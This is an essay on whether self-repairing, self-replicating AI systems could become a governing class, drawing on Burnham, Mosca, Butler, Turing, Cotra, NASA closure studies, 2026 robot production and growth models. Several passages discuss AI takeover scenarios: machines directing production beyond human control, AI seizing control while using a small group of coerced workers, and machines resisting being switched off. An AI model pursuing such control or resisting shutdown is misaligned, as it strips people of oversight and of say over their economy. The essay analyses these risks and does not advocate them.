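# Self-repairing, self-replicating AI as a governing class, and human control of the economy

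## What does it mean to say that machines would be a governing class?

A governing class is a minority that directs what a society produces and enforces its rules, whether or not it owns the property. Feudal lords held that position in medieval Europe, and party officials held it in the Soviet Union. Since the 1860s, writers have asked whether machines could hold it too. Today the question is about self-replicating machines, with artificial intelligence (AI) doing the planning. A group of machines is self-replicating if the machines can together make working copies of every machine in the group.

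In a fully automated economy, driverless excavators dig iron ore and copper. Robots run the power plants and replace worn turbine blades. Some factories make chips and others make robots, which go to work in the mines, power plants and factories, including the factories that built them. AI systems place the orders, schedule the repairs and choose the site of the next plant. People do none of this work. They consume some of what the machines produce, including food, housing, transport and medical care, and the rest goes into making more machines.

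The machine economy is the part of an economy that works this way. It may still depend on people for land, permits or court rulings, so it can fall short of what the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra calls self-sufficient AI, which could survive, repair itself and grow with no humans alive. Some researchers see danger even before that point. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) lists the economic displacement of humans as a hazardous social condition, alongside unsafe races to develop AI.

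Doing all the work in such an economy would not by itself make machines its governing class. Serfs did most of the work in medieval Europe without governing it.

Capital means the durable things people use to produce other things, such as machines and buildings, and also the money invested in them. The return on capital is the income it yields in a year as a share of its value. For example, a robot worth $100,000 that earns $8,000 a year after the costs of energy, repairs and wear returns 8 per cent. A rentier is a person who lives on income from property instead of work. Nobody earns a wage in the machine economy, so people there would live as rentiers, or on what rentiers and governments gave them. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what the people responsible for it intend. A well-aligned planning system would therefore build yachts instead of hospitals if those people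 preferred yachts.

### Owning, directing and commanding

Governing classes have often held three powers at once: ownership of productive property, direction of production and command of force. Ownership is the legal right to receive an asset's income and to make any decisions about it that no contract has assigned to someone else. Direction means deciding what to make, where, and from which materials. Command of force means being able to use police, courts or soldiers to make people comply. A nineteenth-century mill owner owned the mill, ran it, and could count on the magistrate to step in if workers broke the looms. When one person held all three powers, there was little reason to ask which mattered most.

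The Italian political theorist Gaetano Mosca, writing in the 1880s and 1890s, treated political command as the central feature of a ruling class. The essay *Must There be a Ruling Class?* quotes his claim that political power "always has been, and always will be exercised by organised minorities". Mosca argued that the organised few prevail, regardless of the constitution, because each member of a large, scattered majority faces them alone. Their means of ruling vary with the times, and property is only one of those means.

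In *The Managerial Revolution*, the American political theorist James Burnham (1941) instead defined a ruling class by its relation to production. Such a class can keep others away from the chief instruments of production, with the state's backing, and it takes a preferential share of what those instruments produce. Burnham treated legal title as secondary. Feudal lords were the ruling class because they controlled the land and lived off it, even though they weren't landlords in the modern sense.

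Burnham used an imaginary car company to show how separate the roles had become. Managers organise the materials, machines and labour that produce the cars. Executives steer the company towards a profit. Financiers merge it, split it or squeeze it to benefit their other holdings. Most of the stockholders, who legally own it, do nothing but receive dividends when the directors declare them, which makes them pure rentiers in relation to this company. Burnham also drew on an earlier study by Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means of the 200 largest American corporations outside banking. By his account, managements with only small shareholdings controlled 65 per cent of these companies and 80 per cent of the group's combined assets in 1929.

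Burnham predicted from this that the managers would displace the capitalists altogether. His 1941 article in Partisan Review identified the managers as production executives, administrative engineers, government bureau heads and the like. The state would own industry, and the managers would control the state. The Soviet Union was the leading example, and it does show that people can direct industry without owning it. As Global Policy Journal's *James Burnham’s managerialism eighty years later* recounts the argument, Soviet managers and party functionaries controlled production and took a favoured share of the output, though none of them privately owned a factory.

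Burnham's forecast was wrong for the United States and western Europe. He expected the change to be complete about fifty years after the First World War, but private shareholders still own most large companies there. An error that matters a good deal for machines was his claim that income and control cannot stay in different hands for long, because whoever controls access to the factories will soon take the income too. Passive shareholders are still collecting dividends about a century after Berle and Means made their count, partly because they have some power to replace a management that fails them and partly because courts enforce their claims. If Burnham's rule held after all, people who lived on shares in a machine economy would lose their income soon after they lost control of it. They could keep that income for as long as someone enforced their claim if the shareholders' record is the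 better guide.

Who controls force is therefore a separate question from who owns property. In the sixteenth century, the great merchant-bankers of Augsburg, Antwerp and Genoa financed kings and princes, who had the armies, and received privileges and protection in return. Burnham notes that many of the bankers went bankrupt through those dealings. Later capitalists did better, though they too did little of their own fighting. They paid mercenaries, or benefited when workers and peasants fought in revolutions. An owner in a fully automated economy might have to rely on machines to fight as well as to work.

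### The machines, the owners, or no one

Suppose a machine economy produces 100 units of goods a year. People consume 20, and the other 80 go into maintaining and building machines. Three different rulers could be responsible for that split.

The machines may rule. In this case the AI systems that plan production have set the figure at 80, and no person can change it, whoever is listed as owning the shares. Only some of the machines would govern. Burnham insisted that engineers and scientists are highly skilled workers, and reserved "manager" for those who direct and coordinate the whole process. By the same reasoning, an excavator would not belong to the governing class, just as a miner did not. Robots might greatly outnumber people while a handful of planning systems made the decisions, so Mosca's ruling minority could still exist in an economy full of machines.

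The rulers could instead be the people who own shares in the machines. The AI systems are aligned with these owners, who have chosen to reinvest 80 units because they want more later and could choose 50 next year. In this case the governing class is human, and the machines work for it, possibly as its police. People who own nothing have as little say as they would if the machines decided for themselves.

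It is also possible that no one rules and competition determines what firms do. Each firm puts 80 units out of every 100 into expansion because its rivals do. A firm that gave 50 to people would grow more slowly and eventually become too small to matter, so whoever headed it, a person or an AI system, would have to match its rivals. Ordinary capitalism already works partly this way. Burnham observed that every factory had managers but American industry as a whole had none, and that the market coordinated it "without deliberate and explicit management". The capitalists of 1941 still took a preferential share, which is why Burnham could call them a ruling class. Competition among machine-run firms might leave no human group with a preferential share.

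Burnham thought that the easiest way to find a ruling group is to see who gets the biggest incomes. That is a fair rule of thumb for human societies, but it fails here. The 80 units that go to machines could be what the machines take for themselves, an investment that the owners prefer, or spending that the owners need to stay in business, and the accounts would look identical in all three cases. A better test is to ask who could change the split and make the change last. In practice the answer may be a mixture, with owners free to choose inside one country while rivalry between countries limits their choices.

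### Does a class have to know that it is one?

Burnham's account of how classes rise gives good grounds for thinking that machines could be a class without any sense of belonging together. The capitalists who displaced the feudal lords never met to plan it, and they fought each other as well as the lords. The new ideas that helped them were expressed in terms of truth and the welfare of mankind, and came mostly from intellectuals and lawyers. Much of the change took place inside feudal society, as capitalists used their rights to make contracts, lend at interest and hire workers. By the time some of the lords saw the threat, they had very nearly lost. For Burnham, it was "not really at issue" whether the managers of 1941 intended to rule.

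On this view, AI systems in rival companies could form a governing class without a common plan or any awareness of one another. They would only have to collectively control who may use the mines and factories, and direct most of the output to machines. For example, one company might hand its purchasing to an AI system and another its investment decisions, each for sound business reasons.

Others define a class more narrowly. *The Phoney Revolution*, a socialist critique of Burnham, presents the managers as a class with "their own class consciousness, class interests and privileges". This misreads Burnham, who did not require consciousness, but there is a real argument for requiring at least shared interests. If a planning system shuts Firm B out of a mine on the orders of Firm A's shareholders, the shareholders hold the power and the system is their instrument. A thousand such systems working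 for a thousand owners would be separate instruments rather than a class. In Burnham's own account, classes also use their control to benefit themselves, and it is not obvious what would benefit an AI system that has no aims beyond its instructions. Mosca's theory also supports requiring shared interests, since a minority that cannot act together loses the advantage that made it strong.

Burnham's answer to the question of who governs seems the better one. People who can no longer change what the economy produces have lost that power whether or not the machines feel any solidarity. Shared interests matter more when people try to take the power back. Lords and capitalists defended their positions, but machines with no common purpose might let their owners switch them off one at a time, or each might resist only because it cannot meet its production target once it is off. Machines also might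 not need the meetings and loyalties that human classes need to act together. If many firms ran copies of the same AI model, the copies might respond alike to the same situation without any agreement between them.

### From Butler to the "ascended economy"

The English writer Samuel Butler raised the possibility of machines ruling people in 1863. *Darwin Among the Machines*, his half-satirical letter to *The Press* of Christchurch, New Zealand, treats machines as a new kingdom of life, in which the watch descends from the clumsy clocks of the thirteenth century. Butler predicted that machines would one day hold "the real supremacy over the world" and that people would become to them what horses and dogs are to people. He thought people would probably live well, because the machines would need humans to feed, mend and, above all, reproduce them.

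Butler expected machines to treat people kindly only because they would need people to help them reproduce. Butler saw that this need might not last. Machinery already helped to make machinery, and people had every interest in developing the process further, though machines that reproduced by themselves seemed very remote. Once machines could do so, the reason for expecting kind treatment would be gone. Butler ends the letter by calling for the destruction of every machine, and adds that if this is impossible, human servitude has already begun.

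In 1951 the British mathematician Alan Turing took up the theme, citing Butler's later novel *Erewhon*. He argued that machines would come to rule through their intelligence, and did not mention factories or property. Thinking machines would not die, could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, and would soon outstrip human powers, so that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". In a radio talk the same year, Turing considered keeping the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. In Burnham's terms, this safeguard is control of access, and it works only while people can reach the switch and can do without whatever the machines supply.

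Scott Alexander's *Ascended Economy?*, a 2016 essay on his blog Slate Star Codex, applies the argument to firms and shares. It begins with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The company replaces its inventor with a design algorithm, its workers with robots and its chief executive with a business-running AI, and each step raises profits. Then an algorithm-run investment fund buys the company, and the batteries go into trucks that haul raw materials for other automated companies. If this happened everywhere, robot investors would own robot firms with robot workers, and the economy would grow quickly without serving anyone.

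Alexander also reduced the idea to two firms. One makes mining robots from steel and sells them for steel, and the other uses mining robots to produce steel and sells it for mining robots. The two firms could expand indefinitely with no other customers.

Alexander was unsure that such a loop would ever arise. The first companies exist to sell to people, and later companies exist to sell to those companies, so no one has a motive to pay for a loop that serves no one. It would have to form by accident, or through a hundred layers of suppliers, each slightly out of line with the layer it serves. Humans should also remain the stockholders of last resort, because every chain of companies owning companies should end in a person, though Alexander added "is this right?" to this claim. The essay predicts a different future, because a superintelligent AI would probably emerge from a laboratory before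 anyone could build an economy around it. The two-firm loop also requires steelworks and robot factories that can keep themselves running, and multiply, without human hands, a prospect Butler thought very remote.

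## How close are machines to repairing and building one another?

Robots help to build other robots, but no group of machines can yet replicate or maintain itself without people. Today, both the steelworks and the robot factory in Alexander's two-firm loop would stop without human workers. Copying software costs almost nothing, but each new machine takes materials, energy and factory time to build, and then wears out.

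In January 2026, Cotra proposed a test for self-sufficient AI. AI systems would pass if they, with the chips, factories, power plants and robots they rely on, could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died. The result depends on what companies have installed as well as on how capable the AI is. A system capable of running a power plant could still fail if humans had always done the repairs and no robots were on site to take over. Cotra sees this as a strength of the test, because she expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their own work as soon as AI can do it. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years.

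### What the machines would have to do

A data centre, the building that houses the computers AI runs on, shuts down when the power fails and overheats when its pumps stop. Robots would therefore have to look after turbines, transformers and cooling water from the first day. Over the following months, fans, valves and power supplies would start to fail. Replacing them takes a factory for each kind of part, and those factories need steel, copper, plastics and lubricants from other factories.

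Chips are harder. Cotra follows the chain from the specialised mines that yield very pure quartz, through the silicon wafers made from it, to the lithography equipment that prints circuits on the wafers. New chips need new buildings and power sources. Something must also build the lithography equipment, which itself contains chips, and trucks and ships must connect these sites. In the long run, the machines would have to find substitutes for exhausted ores, cope with the heat and pollution from their own industry, and guard against rare dangers such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra thinks this would eventually require science well beyond what people know now.

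Robots that repair other robots also need repair, so a group of machines can have every necessary skill and still gradually stop working because its members break too often. Suppose each robot needs one hour of repair by another robot for every ten hours it works. A tenth of all robot labour then goes into repairing robots, which an economy could sustain. If each robot needs ten hours of repair for every ten hours it works, the robots can do nothing except repair each other.

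### Closure and the last 5 per cent

Closure is the share of its own parts, materials and energy that a production system can make for itself. The idea comes largely from a 1980 NASA summer study. Freitas and Merkle recount in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004) that the study's leaders meant to avoid the controversial subject of full self-replication. Robert Frosch, then head of NASA, insisted on it, and four participants broke away to design a factory on the Moon that could build copies of itself.

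Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe a design for a self-replicating factory on the Moon. A 100-ton "seed" lands and unpacks itself over a year. Paving robots melt the soil into a floor of basalt slabs, and mining robots dig the surrounding ground and haul it to a chemical section, which extracts the useful elements. Other sections make parts and assemble them under a roof of solar cells. The finished factory would produce 100 tons of its own components a year, enough for one complete copy.

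To do this without help, the factory would need three kinds of closure. It must be able to shape matter in every way its own construction requires, supply enough energy in the right form, and control the whole process. Every part also needs tools to make it, and those tools have parts of their own. According to Freitas and Zachary, this list of parts comes to an end only if each part adds fewer than one new part on average. If each adds half a part on average, 1,000 original parts require 500 more, then 250, then 125, and the list stops growing at 2,000.

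The last 10 per cent of closure can require far more raw material than the first 90. Freitas and Zachary calculated how much lunar soil a factory must process for each kilogram of machinery it makes. Reaching 90 per cent closure in materials took 2 to 14 kilograms. Full closure took 45 kilograms if the machines used only 18 common elements, and 2,984 kilograms if they used the 84 elements of American industry. Importing the last 5 to 10 per cent may therefore be cheaper. Freitas and Zachary call these parts "vitamins". They are light but hard to make, and include microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

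At 95 per cent closure, 5 tonnes of imports support 100 tonnes of new machines, so a supplier who withholds the 5 tonnes stops production of all 100. The imports also grow with the factory. If the yearly output of machines doubles ten times, to about 100,000 tonnes, the imports rise to about 5,000 tonnes. Raising closure to 99 per cent would cut them to about 1,000 tonnes, but they would be back at 5,000 after little more than two further doublings. Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016) found the same pattern when they modelled lunar industry in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*. Even if Earth had to send only the computer chips, within a few decades their total weight would be too expensive to launch. Their plan therefore raises the share of electronics made on the Moon from 90 per cent to 95, 99 and finally 100 per cent over successive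 generations of machines.

Weight is a poor guide to dependence, however. The chips in a robot weigh very little, so a factory could make 99.9 per cent of its own parts by weight and still be unable to make one working robot alone. But a factory depends less on its supplier if it has a store of the missing parts. Suppose a factory has 100 tonnes of machines that last ten years, so it must replace 10 tonnes each year, including half a tonne of imported parts. A stockpile of 5 tonnes would keep the factory at its present size for ten years after the supplier cut it off. If the factory grew, the stockpile would run out sooner. In Burnham's terms, the chip supplier controls access to the instruments of production, but for a limited period. A later section discusses whether people could use that dependence as a safeguard.

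Nobody has built the lunar factory. The 1980 team proposed to begin with a computer and robot arms that would assemble another computer and more arms from ready-made sections. Later versions would work from motors, gears and single chips, and the last would build the machines that make those parts. Freitas and Merkle report that NASA's incoming leadership chose not to fund the plan. Most later designs have not been built either. *Mechanical Self-replication* (2024) describes 19 small machines that could together copy themselves from a few types of block, but they would need a supply of those blocks. According to *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026), local manufacture of a limited range of products in space is a credible project for the next few decades, but an unattended industrial network would be much harder to achieve.

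Conditions on Earth are easier in one respect. As Freitas and Zachary point out, the world's industry already makes all the machines it uses, so its parts list closes, but people are involved at almost every stage. The missing "vitamin" for a machine economy on Earth may therefore be human labour, spread thinly over thousands of factories and mines.

### Robots that build robots in 2026

Factories have used robots to make robots for 45 years. The Japanese company Fujitsu Fanuc opened a plant near Lake Yamanaka in January 1981 that ran unattended for one or two shifts out of three. Freitas and Merkle report that it failed economically and closed, and that Fanuc revived the idea in 1998 with a two-armed robot that assembled smaller ones from supplied parts. In 1995 Raj Reddy, head of the robotics institute at Carnegie Mellon University, listed "95% self-replicating systems" among the goals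 he expected to come within reach in twenty years.

The best-known attempt of 2026 is a plant in Liuzhou, in southern China, where the robot maker UBTECH started production on 12 September. Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026) puts its planned capacity at more than 10,000 humanoid robots a year, with one leaving the line every ten minutes. Those figures imply only about 1,700 hours of production a year, or one eight-hour shift on some 210 days, so the plan does not assume round-the-clock production. Each robot takes longer than ten minutes to build, but as MixNews explains, several move through different stages at once.

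UBTECH's robots load, unload, stack and carry materials in the plant, alongside human staff. Specialised machines, robot arms and human workers still do much of the precision assembly, according to Sözcü's *İnsansı robotlar kendi fabrikalarını kurdu*. UBTECH has not disclosed what share of the work its robots do by themselves. People may control the robots remotely for some of their tasks, since UBTECH used remote control as well as AI models for industrial tasks in the first half of the year, according to *Выручка от гуманоидных роботов UBTech выросла на 1445%* (2026).

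UBTECH's sales were far below the new plant's capacity. Gasgoo reports that the company sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026. The company said in January that its Walker S2, a factory model, was at most half as efficient as a human worker. MERICS's *UBTech* cites this as a sign that such robots are still at an early stage. The Walker S2 can change its own battery in about three minutes, but someone still has to repair a worn joint. UBTECH has since announced a Walker S3 with arms that detach quickly, which would make repairs easier for both people and robots. The company says this design cuts the time to repair a fault by 76 per cent.

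Tesla's plans are larger, but its output is less clear. The company began making its Optimus humanoid in Fremont, California, on a line designed for a million robots a year. Tesla Mag's *Optimus* reports that Tesla gave no figure for how many it had built by October 2026, and that Elon Musk, its chief executive, expected to need at least a year to reach 20,000 a week. Tesla's managers call the hand the hardest part to get right. The project also lacks closure because it depends on rare-earth magnets from China, and *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026) lists limits on their supply among the unsolved problems. Tesla and SpaceX are building a chip factory in Texas that would supply Optimus. If the factory works, one group of companies would make both the robots and their chips, but it would still need magnets from outside suppliers.

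HK01's *2026年上半年人形機械人銷量TOP10 優必選出貨逾1.6萬台位居榜首* reports that Unitree, another Chinese maker, had built about 11,000 of a single two-legged model by the end of May 2026, roughly half of them that year. The carmaker XPENG is further behind. It plans to try its IRON robot in some of its own shops in early 2027 and launch it for business customers in the second quarter, according to 聯合新聞網's *陸人形機器人加速商業落地 整機出口將翻倍增長*. Koetsier's *Inside The European Factory Where Robots Are Building Robots* (2026) describes an Agile Robots plant in Munich where robots assemble other robots, but people still fit the hands and do the final assembly.

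Makers shipped more than 38,000 humanoid robots worldwide in the first nine months of 2026. Most of the growth came from theme parks, shops and reception desks. Use in factories and warehouses was still at the proof-of-concept stage, according to the market researcher Counterpoint, cited in IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台*. Ordinary industrial robots, most of them arms fixed in one place, are far more common. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* counts a record 5 million in operation in 2025, 9 per cent more than a year earlier, and more than 600,000 new installations. The federation also found that customers bought only about 7,000 humanoids for industrial and professional use that year. Many were used to gather training data for AI, and carmakers trying them out typically had fewer than ten, according to DCNews'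 *Peste cinci milioane de roboți industriali lucrează deja*.

All of this corresponds to the first stage of the NASA plan, in which robots assemble robots from ready-made sections, and people still do some of the assembling. Since Fanuc, companies have made progress mainly in how many robots they can build and how many different tasks one robot can attempt, and much less in closure.

### Ten years or fifty?

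Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population could exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, puts the chance of one within twenty years at under 10 per cent. His median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens. They explain their reasons in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate.

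Lee expects humanoid robots to spread slowly, as other working machines have. Six years before the debate, he saw Starship's small delivery robots carrying lunches around a university campus and wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still far from everywhere, and Lee suspects that repairs, human attendants and thin profits held them back. Waymo's driverless cars also work, but will still need years to replace most taxis. Even after someone builds a humanoid that can do what a human body does, Lee thinks it would take another 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or a billion that are cheap and easy to repair.

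Lee also doubts that such a prototype is near. Human hands have a great many touch sensors and can pick things up without crushing them. A human body can work for decades and heals when it is cut, whereas a robot whose elbow motor fails every week is not worth buying. Cotra suspects that robots are limited more by their "brains" than by their bodies, as she thinks self-driving cars were. If so, better AI could make existing robots much more useful. Lee allows that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do a lot if people redesigned other machines to suit them.

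Lee and Cotra also disagree about know-how. Lee argues that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on much of this knowledge by then, since automating scarce chip workers would be profitable. AI may also become good enough at learning to work out the rest from textbooks and trial and error, she says. Clara Collier, who chaired the debate, pointed out that this incentive is weaker in the many small industries that supply the chip industry. Cotra answered that general-purpose robots could learn those jobs without a separate development effort for each.

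Lee's best argument seems to be that companies usually find it cheaper to have a specialised machine do 95 or 99 per cent of a job and pay a person to do the rest. The remaining work is scattered among mines, forests, telephone poles and crawl spaces around the world, so a few people in one place could not do it all. This is another form of the closure problem, in which the missing part is labour. A firm that makes good profits with one worker per machine has little reason to spend heavily on removing that worker.

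Cotra asked whether it would be right to extrapolate if good robot bodies existed and production doubled every year. Lee accepted that manufacturing costs fall predictably once production takes off, but not that reliability improves predictably too. If makers ship 50,000 humanoids in 2026 and double that every year, they will have built about 100 million by the end of 2036. That total would match Lee's lower figure at about the end of Cotra's ten years, but only if none of the robots wear out and all are good enough for industrial work. Most of the robots sold in 2026 are not doing such work.

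Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. Shipments in 2026 count somewhat against him. He cares at least as much about cost and repair, where the evidence still favours him, since Tesla does not expect to finish improving Optimus's reliability and working life until the end of 2027. Cotra also thinks that AI far more intelligent than people might bypass the present industrial system by inventing tiny self-replicating machines that are partly biological. Lee grants that sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find some way, but thinks it could take decades. Robot production in 2026 offers little evidence on that disagreement.

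### How many people do the machines still need?

Full self-sufficiency is a late milestone. In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposes several weaker ones based on what would happen to a sector's output if all the people in it stopped work. Today, output would fall by 100 per cent in every major sector, since even a combine harvester does not plan or gather a harvest alone. A sector reaches "adequacy" when output would fall by less than that. At "parity", losing the AI would slow the sector more than losing the people. At "supremacy", output would rise if the people left, as in chess, where a human partner can only make a computer play worse.

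Cotra applies these thresholds separately to AI research and to the production of AI, which includes chips, chip factories and power plants. She thinks research is already close to adequacy and could reach parity a couple of years after that. Physical production would follow as AI learned the necessary skills and companies made enough robots. There may be no clear moment when production becomes self-sufficient, because people would still do odd jobs throughout the system and nobody would be sure which of them were irreplaceable.

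Another measure is the number of people needed to keep a given population of AI systems running. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions, and would like someone to map every stage of production and track how the number falls. What those people have to know also matters. Lee thinks an AI could run a whole society, making the high-level decisions and directing people through cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could replace those people at a reasonable cost. He hopes they would refuse, and thinks it would take tens of millions of them.

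An AI in that position would already be directing production, much as feudal lords did while depending on serfs for their food. Cotra also thinks that AI systems could take control of the world while they still needed people for important physical tasks. People could resist more easily if the machines needed many of them. Tens of millions of workers could halt production by refusing to work. If the machines needed only a few hundred or a few thousand, Cotra warns, a small group of willing or coerced people might be enough to do the work.

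## How fast could an economy of self-building machines grow?

An economy that needed no human workers could grow much faster than any before it, because it could manufacture its own workforce. Today a mining firm that buys a second excavator must also find a second driver, and once every driver has one, another excavator adds almost nothing. Rich countries have therefore grown mainly by finding ways for each worker to produce more. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) puts that improvement at about 2 per cent a year since the Industrial Revolution. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, notes that Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce. Most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment, since extra factories would have nobody to staff them.

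Robots that can drive, dig and build would remove this limit. A country could put most of its output into more excavators and robots to drive them, and the larger stock of both would produce still more the next year. An industrial explosion is the rapid growth in physical output that could follow once robots and factories can build more robots and factories. Its speed is easiest to state as a doubling time, which is how long output or the stock of machines takes to double.

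### A small economy of robots and tools

The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it uses its products to make more of the same products. In a simple example, the only products are robots and tools. One robot with one tool makes 2.4 new units a year, each either a robot or a tool. A fifth of all robots and tools wear out every year.

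The economy starts with 100 robots and 100 tools. Fifty robots, each using one tool, make more robots, and the other fifty make tools. In a year they produce 120 of each. After wear, 80 of the original robots and 80 of the original tools remain, so the economy ends the year with 200 of each, twice what it started with. At that rate, it has more than 100,000 of each after ten years.

Growth this fast depends on the right proportions. With 100 robots and only 25 tools, 75 robots would stand idle. The best plan would be to make only tools for a year, which would leave 80 robots and 80 tools, and yearly doubling could start from there. In an economy with hundreds of products, von Neumann's method finds the proportions that let every industry grow together at the fastest rate.

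If people consume half the output, half the pairs make goods for people and the rest make 60 robots and 60 tools. After 20 of each wear out, the stock rises from 100 of each to 140, a growth rate of 40 per cent a year, which doubles the stock in about two years. In general, the growth rate equals the share of output reinvested, times the number of new units each existing unit can make in a year, minus the share that wears out. Here that is 0.5 × 1.2 − 0.2 = 0.4. If people consumed five-sixths of the output, the machines could only replace what wears out.

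Trammell and Korinek use the same equation in their review of economists' models. They add that the growth rate would rise if technology kept improving, so the number of robots might double in the first year and triple in the second.

Closure matters so much to growth because a single missing part can sharply limit it. Suppose each robot needs a chip that the economy cannot make, and a foreign supplier delivers 100 a year. The robots also salvage chips from worn-out robots. In the first year, 100 new chips and 20 salvaged ones are just enough for the 120 new robots, which bring the total to 200. From then on chips are short, and the total rises by only 100 a year, however many factories there are. After ten years there are 1,100 robots instead of 102,400. If the chips wear out along with the robots, the total never passes 500, because at that point replacements use the whole year's supply.

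### Binder's estimate for the American economy

Binder applied von Neumann's method to real industries. He assumed artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do human work at a competitive cost, and argued that such AI could also operate robots. He used the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The entry for aluminium smelting, for example, covers electricity, ore and machining. The latest detailed tables describe 402 industries in 2017, and companion tables list the equipment and buildings each industry holds.

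Binder estimated how fast an economy could grow if robots and computers replaced its human workers and every production method stayed as it was in 2017. He found that output could double roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for the time it takes to build things. If the economy reinvested half its output, both output and the flow of goods to people would double every 20 months.

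Steelworks, power stations and factory buildings limit the speed of growth more than robots do, because they take much longer to produce their own value in new equipment. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of labour costing $30 an hour pays for itself in about six weeks. In the first part of his series *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates that in the fastest-growing economy, construction would rise from 4.7 to 19.5 per cent of output and machinery from 1.1 to 17.1 per cent. Robots would make up only 1.4 per cent.

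The series also shows how much the answer depends on the assumptions. The table below turns its growth rates into doubling times, and each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| What the calculation includes | Plants keep today's hours | Plants run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Cost of robots and computers | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Costlier mining and energy | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
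| Construction delays | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| Consumption, from a standard model of saving | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

"Roughly every year" is therefore a fair summary of how often an economy that reinvests everything would double, but two to three years is closer if people consume a good deal. Binder also claims that even a tenfold increase in the cost of the machines that replace workers would have no significant effect on growth. But in the series, making both robots and computing ten times as costly lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 years to 2.1 at today's hours.

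The first doubling of the whole economy would take longer because the present economy, like the one with 100 robots and 25 tools, has the wrong proportions. It makes many consumer goods and services but not much machinery. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models the change while holding people's consumption at its present level. Machinery and metal production double within months. Electricity, which he treats as the best single measure of the economy's size, takes about four years to double and roughly two more to double again. Electricity grows more slowly because power stations need a lot of capital and the industry is already large, which leaves less spare capacity elsewhere to divert into it.

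Binder expects the true rate to be higher, because companies designed the methods of 2017 around human workers. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models an economy without offices, where average plants run more like the best ones and use cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. It also brings back some older methods because labour would cost almost nothing. A steel mill in 1947, for example, employed more people than a modern one but needed less machinery for each ton of steel. With these changes, output doubles in four to eight months. This estimate is less certain than the first, partly because it assumes that AI would eliminate all the time now spent on permits and other regulation.

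### Three stages of an industrial explosion

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimated a similar speed a year earlier in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they describe as a rough research note. They expect three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, watching through phone cameras and advising each person on the job. They estimate that this could double each worker's output, triple firms' output through better management, and double the number of manual workers as people leave office jobs. Together these gains would raise physical output about tenfold. They say in the paper's shorter version that this could happen within a few years.

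Robots then replace the human workers and begin to build more robots. In the last stage, machines too small to see would do the building, and their number might double in days or weeks. The evidence for this is that fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. These animals can't do industrial work such as making steel, so the comparison shows only how fast complicated things can reproduce. Davidson and Hadshar offer it as a limit on the possible speed.

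They made two estimates for the robot stage. The first is based on American manufacturing, which produces about 48 cents of value a year for each dollar of physical capital, so it would take about two years to reproduce that capital. Running factories day and night under better management might cut this to a year or less. The second starts from a $100,000 robot doing work worth $240,000 a year, which would pay for itself in five months. New robots also need new factories, which raises the figure to one or two years, but savings on human planners and managers then lower it. The estimate in the main text is about a year, while the appendix concludes with "a few years". The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

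Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the first of these methods, so the agreement with Binder is weaker evidence than it looks. They also expect growth to accelerate as makers gain experience, an effect his basic calculation leaves out. They think the number of robots would double one to five times before the growth rate itself doubled. If that took three doublings of a year each, the next three would take a year and a half in total.

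### Why most economists expect much slower growth

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* describes a survey of 69 leading economists that closed in February 2026. Their median forecast was for the American economy to grow by 2.5 per cent a year. The institute also asked them to imagine that by 2030 AI could match a highly competent chief executive and robots could do every task in autonomous factories. Their median forecast then rose only to 3.5 per cent, compared with the 100 per cent growth of an economy that doubles every year.

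Part of this gap arises because the economists forecast gross domestic product (GDP), which counts goods at their prices, whereas Binder counts physical output. If steel became a hundred times more plentiful and almost free, GDP might rise very little. But the difference in measures cannot explain why factories that run themselves would add only one percentage point. Some of the economists pointed to the years it takes to build power plants and data centres, a delay that Binder's calculation already includes. Others expected wars, ageing populations or political instability, which his calculation leaves out, to hold growth back.

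*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces the dispute largely to "weak links", tasks that hold back everything else. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) builds a model on this idea, in which every task is essential and doing more of one does little to make up for doing less of another. Making a third of the economy infinitely productive would raise total output by less than a fifth. If automation continues on its historical path, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040. It then explodes shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always require people.

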